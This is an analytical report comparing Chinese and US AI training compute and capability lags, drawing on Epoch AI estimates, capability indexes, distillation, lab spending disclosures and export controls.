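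The estimate for Doubao-pro is therefore physically plausible, even though its inputs are weak. ByteDance's paper gives some evidence of a large run, but not one of that size. It describes a production model with hundreds of billions of parameters that trained for several weeks on trillions of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this model used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with an upper bound of 8 × 10^24, which is well below GPT-4's training compute.

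Hidden training runs could explain the growing lag only if they were more common now than in 2021. They may be, because companies had less reason to hide them when a record-sized model was good publicity. But several of the largest Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meituan, now publish their models' active parameter counts, and none of those models clearly exceeds GPT-4's compute, so the slower growth among these developers appears to be real. The most important uncertainty in the series since 2024 is whether ByteDance's growth has also slowed, which is unknown.

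### What analysts published at the time

Published statements about the compute gap used several measures, and two of the four below did not give a lag in months.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Months | Well-documented lag at the nearest date in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao | Chinese models with GPT-3 | None given; 16 from the release dates | 31 (end of 2022) |
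| April 2024 | Rahman and colleagues | Number of models above 10^23 FLOP | None | 21 (end of 2023) |
| January 2025 | Epoch AI | Trends in the largest models | 24 or 18 looking forwards; 16 looking backwards | 22 (end of 2024) |
| 2026 | AI Agent Knowledge Base | Total training compute of each country's labs | 30 from the dates given | 34 (end of 2025) |

In 2023, Ding and Xiao correctly concluded that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training compute. But GPT-3 was almost three years old by then. PaLM had used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 a year earlier, and GPT-4 had just come out.

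The study also used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, which makes the lag look shorter. PanGu-α came out 11 months after GPT-3 and had more parameters, but it was trained with only about a fifth of the compute. The study says that Yuan 1.0 appeared within a year of GPT-3, but its table dates the model to October 2021, which is more than a year after.

The compute column of that table needs checking before anyone reuses it. The table lists ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the figure in the text. It lists the older ERNIE 3.0 at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, but the model's 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens imply 2.3 × 10^22, almost 10,000 times as much.

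In 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, including 43 from the United States and 19 from China. That 2.3-to-one ratio compares the number of models and doesn't measure a time lag. The matched-level lag at this threshold was about 20 months, from Google's Meena in January 2020 to Yuan 1.0. By the time the count was published, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 200 times the threshold compute.

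Epoch AI's 2025 trend lines imply a backward-looking lag of 16 months, which is between the 13 and 22 months that the two series give for the end of 2024. This is plausible because the trend is fitted to the ten largest models in each group, so one doubtful estimate affects it less than it would a series of record models.

Epoch AI projected that the Chinese trend would reach the non-Chinese level of January 2025 about two years later, around January 2027. The largest estimate for any US model in January 2025 was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If China's largest training run grows 2.9-fold a year from Kimi K3, it would reach that level in April 2027, three months later than projected. This is a rough check because it compares the largest models rather than the trend lines, but the forecast has held up fairly well. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is right, China was already close to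 that level in 2024.

A 2026 claim credited to the newsletter Exponential View is that Chinese labs had as much training compute at the end of 2025 as US labs had in mid-2023. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, an unsigned wiki page, repeats the claim without naming its origin in the text. The page calls the difference "approximately eighteen months", but the two dates are 30 months apart. It also says that scaling would predict a capability gap of two to three years, which fits 30 months but not 18.

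The claimed lag of 30 months is close to the 25 and 34 months that the two series give for the end of 2025. However, the claim covers all the compute that labs can use for training after setting some aside to serve customers, while the series cover single training runs. Without the original calculation, the claim is weak evidence for the lag in either measure.

### Changes in the world and changes in the data

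Two published lag figures can differ because Chinese or US developers released larger models, or because someone revised the estimates for old ones. An analyst can separate these causes by recalculating the lag for every year from the same copy of the database. Differences between years in the new series reflect new models. If the new figure for a year differs from the one originally published, the difference comes from revisions or a change of method.

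The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 4.56 × 10^24 FLOP in the March 2025 copy to 3.3 × 10^24 by August 2026. Epoch AI calculated the earlier figure from chip-hours, while the later one is in line with the count of parameters and tokens. At 2.9-fold annual growth, this revision lengthens a catch-up time that starts from DeepSeek-V3 by about four months, although the model itself had not changed. The large revisions to Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 affect converted lags but neither of the two series, because neither model has been matched with a Chinese record so far.

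Other revisions would not change the series. If Epoch AI withdrew its estimate for GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro would become the record model for the end of 2024, but the matching US model and the 13-month lag would stay the same.

For 2022 and 2023, the choice of data affects the lag figures more than actual events do. The two series differ by 15 months at the end of 2022 and by 11 months a year later, so they also show different changes in the lag over 2023. The claim that China nearly caught up in those years depends on the estimates for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and SenseChat.

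The increase since the end of 2024 depends much less on the data. The lag at the date rose by 18 months in both series, from 13 to 31 months in one and from 22 to 40 in the other. No Chinese model in either series reached a new US record level during that time, which was also about 18 months, so the lag grew by about a month each month, the fastest rate possible. Revising the old estimates would change the starting point, but only a larger Chinese run than any now known could change the direction of the trend.

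## What the compute lag can be used to infer

Kimi K3 came out 40 months after the US model with the same training compute, but only about five months after US models with the same capabilities. People use the compute lag to judge how good Chinese models are, how much compute a lab has, and how well export controls work, but the lag alone isn't enough to judge any of these.

### How far behind Chinese models are in capability

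The most detailed capability figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method comes from educational testing, as scaling01 explains. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A statistical fit finds the values that best predict all the observed scores, so models don't all have to take the same tests. On this index, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months.

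From early test results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the range of scores means K3's lag could be about three to seven months.

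Other estimates are similar. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. For November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Date | Chinese models | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
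|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best at each date | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest | US government tests | about 8 | Axios |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (6.1 by trend line) | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 (2.9 by trend line) | scaling01 |
| November 2026 | GLM 5.3 | Epoch AI comparison | 6 to 7 | Tom's Hardware |

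The two results for K3 differ so much because the indexes weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Some published gaps measure differences in model ratings rather than time. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's latest AI Index, reported that the gap had shrunk to 2.7%. This is the difference between ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

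All the lags in months depend on release dates, which may understate how far behind Chinese developers are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead because US developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

### Why the capability lag is shorter

GPT-4 and K3 took about the same amount of compute to train, but GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI, 30 points lower than K3. Most of that difference comes from better algorithms, data and post-training, and from the extra compute that newer models use while answering. Developers in both countries have benefited from these improvements, so a new Chinese model trained with 2023 levels of compute is far better than a US model from 2023.

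Algorithmic progress shortens the capability lag even if neither country has better algorithms than the other. If both use equally efficient methods, the gap is the same size as before, but US progress covers it faster because efficiency is growing as well as compute:

Capability lag (in years) ≈ ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency growth).

The Institute for Progress estimates that leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculates that this compute advantage alone should put US labs 13 months ahead in capability. If compute grows 4.8-fold a year, 16-fold growth takes 21 months. For it to take 13 months, compute and efficiency together have to grow about 13-fold a year, which means efficiency has to grow 2.7-fold a year.

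At the same combined rate, the projected 110-fold gap between K3 and the US record shrinks from 36 months to 22.

Part of the remaining difference exists because the best US models aren't the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and Grok 4 scores 147.4, although Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute. If the best US models of mid-2026 used no more training compute than GPT-5, they used at most three times as much as K3, which would be a lead of at most five months at the combined rate. The developers haven't published enough to check this.

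**Post-training.** Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025 and a reasoning version in July. Epoch AI lists the training compute of both as 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the July version scored 145.3, up from 139.4, a gain equal to five months of progress at the frontier. Either the extra post-training took little compute or the estimate leaves that compute out.

Compute estimates that leave out post-training can also hide part of the US lead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use over half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Only the share of that computing used in final training runs affects the compute lag.

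**Distillation.** Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that is

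6 × 32 billion × 4 billion = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. DeepSeek's student of that size scored 62% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. But DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. If Alibaba trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, like its 72-billion-parameter version, pre-training had already taken 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation is a cheap way to add skills to a model, but the model still needs a large pre-training run first.

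Estimates of how much distillation shortens the lag are rough. The Institute for Progress estimates that it cuts about 6.5 months, half of the 13-month lead the institute expects from compute. Saif Khan, a policy researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold compute gap.

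If the 6.5-month estimate is right, distillation explains the whole difference between the expected and observed leads, so Chinese developers did not have better algorithms overall. Epoch AI doubts that they did, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute and US developers can copy published Chinese methods.

If distillation becomes harder, the capability lag could grow without any change in the compute lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the capability lag could then reach nine months. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Because the capability lag depends partly on distillation, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States.

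### Do sparse models make FLOP a poor guide?

Training compute arguably deserves less weight now that so many large models are sparse. A FLOP count leaves out inactive parameters, but these also store things the model has learned. K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, while the original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. If a sparse design produces a better model for the same compute, a country that uses sparser models will look further behind than it is.

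In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2 Thinking, a sparse reasoning model from November 2025, scores 145.1 on the ECI with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 scores 138.7 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 83 times as much compute.

Sparsity doesn't fully explain this. Grok-3 came out nine months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was also trained with relatively little compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP), scores slightly higher than Grok-3 too. So the example shows that training compute is a poor guide to performance when models differ in age and post-training, but it doesn't show how much sparsity contributes.

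Sparsity distorts the comparison between countries only if Chinese models are sparser. They may be, but this is hard to check because the leading US developers don't publish their models' designs. Sparse models also have requirements that FLOP doesn't measure. For example, the chips running K3 have to keep all its parameters in memory, not only the active ones.

### When comparing the two lags is circular

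A lag in compute imputed from benchmark scores is a capability lag, so comparing it with the measured capability lag proves little. If a Chinese developer matched a US model's scores with a tenth of the compute, an analyst using imputed figures would find equal compute and wrongly conclude that the Chinese developer was no more efficient.

GLM-4-Plus shows how this can mislead. Based on imputed compute, it was nine months behind the United States at release, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released a month later and with published parameter and token counts, was 18 months behind. Looking only at GLM-4-Plus might suggest that capability follows compute closely, because its compute lag is close to the average capability lag of seven months.

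Imputed US figures, such as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cause the same problem. Comparing K3 with GPT-4 is safer because neither estimate uses test scores. Epoch AI's January 2025 trends are also fairly safe, since adding imputed values hardly changed them.

### What a final run says about a lab's resources

A lab's final training runs use only a small part of its research compute. Denain and Wu compared the two at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

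| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, the researchers estimated the cost of each released model from its training compute. Companies pay for training before they release a model, so the researchers matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each run used the same rental price of compute for every model, since an error in the assumed price would affect them all.

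MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to 12.2% (90% range 6.4% to 23.5%). That figure is a lower bound because the research spending still includes Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers outside computing services but not the servers it owns.

The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5% of its FLOP instead of 9.6%.

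Comparing only final runs can greatly understate the gap between labs. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on all R&D compute. The second ratio is probably too low because the two labs' figures cover different periods. If OpenAI's spending rose to the projected $9 billion in 2025 and was spread evenly within each year, it spent about $8 billion during MiniMax's reporting period, or 57 times as much as MiniMax.

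A lab that follows others should need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of its resources on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish a typical ratio, so there is no reliable way to estimate a lab's total resources from the size of its final run.

### National capacity

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argues that total computing power matters more than matching a particular model. He compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. The United States has about ten times China's compute, so it can run more experiments, support more AI companies and deploy far more AI systems across its economy.

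Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched them on Arena, but on the ECI Chinese models were always at least four months behind. His argument about total compute doesn't depend on that forecast.

His own figures show how little of a country's computing power a single run can take. He estimates that Huawei obtained enough chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to equal about a million Nvidia H100s. With 30% utilisation and 75% uptime, a 90-day run of K3's size would need

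2.2 × 10^25 / (90 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 13,000 H100s,

or 1.3% of that total. The size of China's largest run therefore depends much more on how many chips one developer can gather and is willing to commit than on how many the country has.

Published compute ratios between the two countries also compare different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one.

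| What the ratio compares | US advantage |
|---|---|
| National compute, Heim | about 10 times |
| National compute, Parrack | 9 times |
| Compute available to leading labs, Institute for Progress | about 16 times |
| Largest runs with published estimates, Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 23 times |

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a wider range in January 2026. He said that US compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times), according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) presents this as a comparison between US and Chinese labs, but the translation is more hedged, and "ours" could mean China's compute or Alibaba's. As a conference remark, it is better evidence of how a leading Chinese developer sees the gap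 than of its exact size.

Lin also said that serving customers takes up the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others devote a huge amount to next-generation research. The gap in research compute could therefore be much larger than the gap in total compute. For example, if a US lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese lab and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese lab uses a fifth, the US lab has 25 times as much compute for research.

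### The effect of export controls

Measuring the effect of export controls requires knowing how large the lag would have been without them. The lag was already growing before the first chip controls in October 2022, and Chinese developers have other constraints. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese labs, particularly startups, to both export controls and limited capital.

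The balance probably differs between companies. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans and had never been money. Two years later, DeepSeek was talking to outside investors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many of them would therefore struggle to pay for a training run the size of Grok 4's even if they could buy the chips freely.

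Anthropic considers the controls more important. It argues that a shortage of compute holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and distilling US models. It claims that closing both routes could secure a US capability lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in that policy.

The length of the compute lag does not show whether export controls have worked. The lag can be short even if the controls are effective because, as Heim points out, they affect a whole industry more than any one training run. A developer can give its scarce chips to a flagship model, leaving too few for experiments or customers, without lengthening the lag. A long lag could also result from a lack of money or a preference for smaller models.

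Events soon after a rule change can be more informative. In late 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware then cited reports that Asian data centres had unused capacity and that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The reports about Z.ai link a specific rule to one company's plans. But US labs were also making distillation harder at about the same time, so it will still be difficult to tell how much of any later slowdown comes from the chip rules.
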